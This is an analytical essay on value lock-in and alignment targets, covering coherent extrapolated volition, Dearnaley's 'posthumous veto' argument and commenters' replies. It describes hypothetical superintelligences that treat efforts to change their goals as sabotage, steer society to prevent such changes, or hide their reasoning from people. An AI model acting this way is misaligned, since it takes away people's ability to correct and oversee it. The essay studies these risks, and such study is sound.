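Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He later decided that the AI shouldn't start with such cautious rules, because they could make its developers' mistakes too hard to correct.

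The reference point here is the people who exist when the AI starts running. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in Arbital's wiki on AI alignment, argues that if someone took a pill that made him want to murder children, murdering children would not become right. On this theory, what is right for a person at a given moment depends on extrapolating the mind he has at that moment, so changing him later doesn't change the answer. An AI with this target would gain nothing by making people easier to please.

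Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* rejects having the AI simply predict what people will think in a thousand years, because the AI would affect what they came to think, and if it did nothing, they might accidentally drug themselves into permanent bliss. The AI therefore needs a rule for which changes count as improvements. The article suggests counting changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. The rule also has to exclude anything that changes minds without giving a reason, such as a spinning pattern that happens to disrupt the brain.

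#### A way to start

Yudkowsky intended the extrapolation "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want", so he did not mean it to govern people for ever. The answer might be a different AI, a legislature or a constitution. If people wouldn't want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes at all, the AI would shut down. He also wanted to avoid irreversible steps. An AI that started from humanity's shared wishes could later decide to act on each person's wishes separately, but one that started from separate individuals could not revise the rules between them.

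He hoped that people would stay in charge of their future. The AI would give their present decisions some weight, but a prediction that they would later be horrified could outweigh those decisions. As people became wiser, their decisions would come closer to their extrapolated wishes, until they could simply vote. He describes the AI's role as emergency first aid, to give humanity time to grow up.

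He also thought the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. This would reduce one kind of influence, but it would also leave people unable to check a machine that was changing the world based on its predictions of what they would want.

#### Value change inside the calculation

To find out what people would want if they had grown up further together, the AI has to simulate them growing up. Their values would change along the way, so the AI must decide during the simulation which changes to accept, even though the simulation was meant to answer that question.

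For example, suppose the AI simulates Anna hearing more arguments about meat. If she hears a farmer first, she distrusts the vegan who follows and goes on eating meat. If she hears the vegan first, she distrusts the farmer and stops eating meat. Both versions of Anna know more than the real one. Letting her judge with hindsight doesn't show which choice is right, because she would be glad of her choice either way. Dearnaley points out that hindsight also fails for heroin, because the drug changes the judgement of people who try it.

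Yudkowsky would count Anna's two outcomes as spread and leave the decision to her. That is a good answer, but it means the reference is fixed only on questions where nearly every way of extrapolating leads to the same conclusion. Arbital suggests that nearly everyone would agree on not being turned into paperclips, but might never agree on pizza toppings. Nobody knows whether embryo editing is more like the first question or the second. If people would not agree on it, the extrapolation gives the AI no verdict for Clara, and the AI could still influence her through everything else it does.

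Someone also has to choose the definition, and Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different final answers, each best by its own standard. He also had not solved the problem that the AI's output would be one of the main influences on the future it was trying to predict, which threatened to make the calculation circular. According to Arbital, the whole project is far too difficult for a first attempt at a superintelligence.

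### Deciding for later generations

Dearnaley thinks that every fixed reference leads to the same dilemma. If his descendants decided that the reference was a mistake, a superintelligence committed to it would treat their attempt to remove it as sabotage and stop them. More likely, it would predict the change of mind and steer society away from it years in advance. He calls this a "posthumous veto". An AI that let them remove the reference would respect those descendants, but the reference would then last only until people's values had drifted far enough for them to want it gone.

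A gentle pull toward the fixed reference doesn't avoid the dilemma. Even a pull of 1 percent a year limits drift if nobody can switch it off. But if later generations could repeal it, and each had a 5 percent chance of doing so, it would have only about an 8 percent chance of surviving fifty generations.

Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto, and imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the United States in 2000. Interracial marriage would have horrified many of them, including most abolitionists. He is sure that something about a good future would horrify us too. So he considers letting one broad-minded person look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, which could prevent a disaster without letting anyone design the future. Yet he guesses that humanity's extrapolated wishes might include a bill of rights that permanently bound everyone, even if people later changed their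 minds. He wouldn't write one himself, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

More recent work suggests that many people may be able to build lasting anchors. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), advanced AI might let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely, and other technologies might let them shape the preferences of future generations. A world government without rivals could keep its constitution for an extremely long time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) adds that values locked into governing systems can persist after moral understanding has moved beyond them. If many people can build such anchors, leaving values unanchored may not keep them open to change, because someone less careful could anchor them instead.

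The obvious response is to wait, and Dearnaley sees no hurry to fix a permanent goal. He illustrates why with invented figures, in which humanity can build superintelligence in 10 years with a 10 percent risk of extinction, or in 110 years with a 5 percent risk. He assumes that the total good humanity achieves grows with the cube of time as it spreads through the galaxy. Measured a million years from now, the delay would reduce that total by about 3 × 100/1,000,000 = 0.03 percent, but it would raise the chance of surviving to enjoy it from 90 to 95 percent, a relative increase of more than 5 percent. The result depends on caring as much about the distant future as about the present.

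Waiting is possible only while people can still hold AI back. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that as hardware spreads and algorithms improve, governments could lose that ability, perhaps without anyone knowing when it happened. He recommends acting early to keep the option.

People could also build the AI first and keep the power to change its goal. A value learner accepts corrections to its model of human values, but not to its goal of serving them. Researchers have proposed ways to make an AI indifferent to changes to its goal, though they dispute how well these work. Even if one worked, Dearnaley thinks people would have to make a final decision before they had changed too much to be trusted with it, and he expects them to keep putting it off.

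### Replies to Dearnaley

Some readers of the 2026 post thought an aligned superintelligence would deal with this problem by itself. One argued it would know people are unsure what they want and wouldn't simply go along with their current wishes. The same reader hoped that if developers could align an AI well enough to avoid extinction, they would have aligned it well enough to solve this problem later.

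Dearnaley answered that he already assumed an AI that studied people closely, and that studying them would only help it keep up with their changing values. An AI can understand that values are drifting without having any reason to stop the drift. It would have a reason if people at the outset cared about what their descendants would become, as many do. But once those people had died, acting on their concern would mean putting their wishes ahead of those of the living. The AI would then be using past values as an anchor and would face the same dilemma.

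Another commenter thought that learning should change only what people want as a means to something else (instrumental values), not what they want for its own sake (terminal values). The commenter believed that no fact about the world can show that a terminal value is mistaken. For example, someone might want all humans to flourish but think that one race is subhuman. When he gets to know people of that race, he drops the false belief and keeps the value. The commenter therefore wanted to lock in terminal values as soon as superintelligence arrives. If all moral progress works like this example, people could do that and still go on learning.

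The argument is right that people have reason, by their present standards, to fear changes in what they care about most. But the example works only because the man already cared about all humans. A slaveholder who cared only about his own people could learn every fact about the people he enslaved and keep the same terminal values, and locking them in would have made his indifference permanent.

The AI would also need to know which values were terminal. The commenter suggests asking people why they want something until they reply that they just do. Anna might say in January that she just wants the Sunday roasts, and on another day that she wants her father's company and doesn't mind what they eat. An AI that recorded the roasts as terminal would protect them for ever because of one careless answer. Dearnaley adds that many Christians have a basic wish to become better Christians, which means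 changing their own goals. The commenter thinks most people who say they value such change are confused. If some of them do value it, an immediate lock-in would violate one of the values it was supposed to protect.

The same commenter made a more modest proposal, in which a superintelligence would cure diseases, make the world much better by people's current standards, set up a system to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, and then switch itself off. Of all these proposals, this comes closest to leaving value change to people. The AI would still have a large influence, because a world without disease would change what people care about, but after the shutdown the AI and people would no longer keep adjusting to each other.

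The system it left behind would have to withstand centuries of people trying to find ways around it. A simple system might fail, and one clever enough to succeed might itself be a powerful AI that nobody could switch off. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a similar problem in guaranteeing how a country's AI systems will behave. A guarantee about one system is worth little unless that system also refuses to help build a successor that lacks the guarantee, and preserving the guarantee over many generations would be harder still. The same technology could lock in bad principles.

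Switching off the AI wouldn't end the drift, either. People could still use embryo clinics and brain implants to change themselves beyond recognition, though probably more slowly and without a superintelligence to suggest the next step. They would also face new diseases without its help. The ban on building another would restrict their descendants much less than fixing everything they may value, but Clara's grandchildren might still want to lift it.
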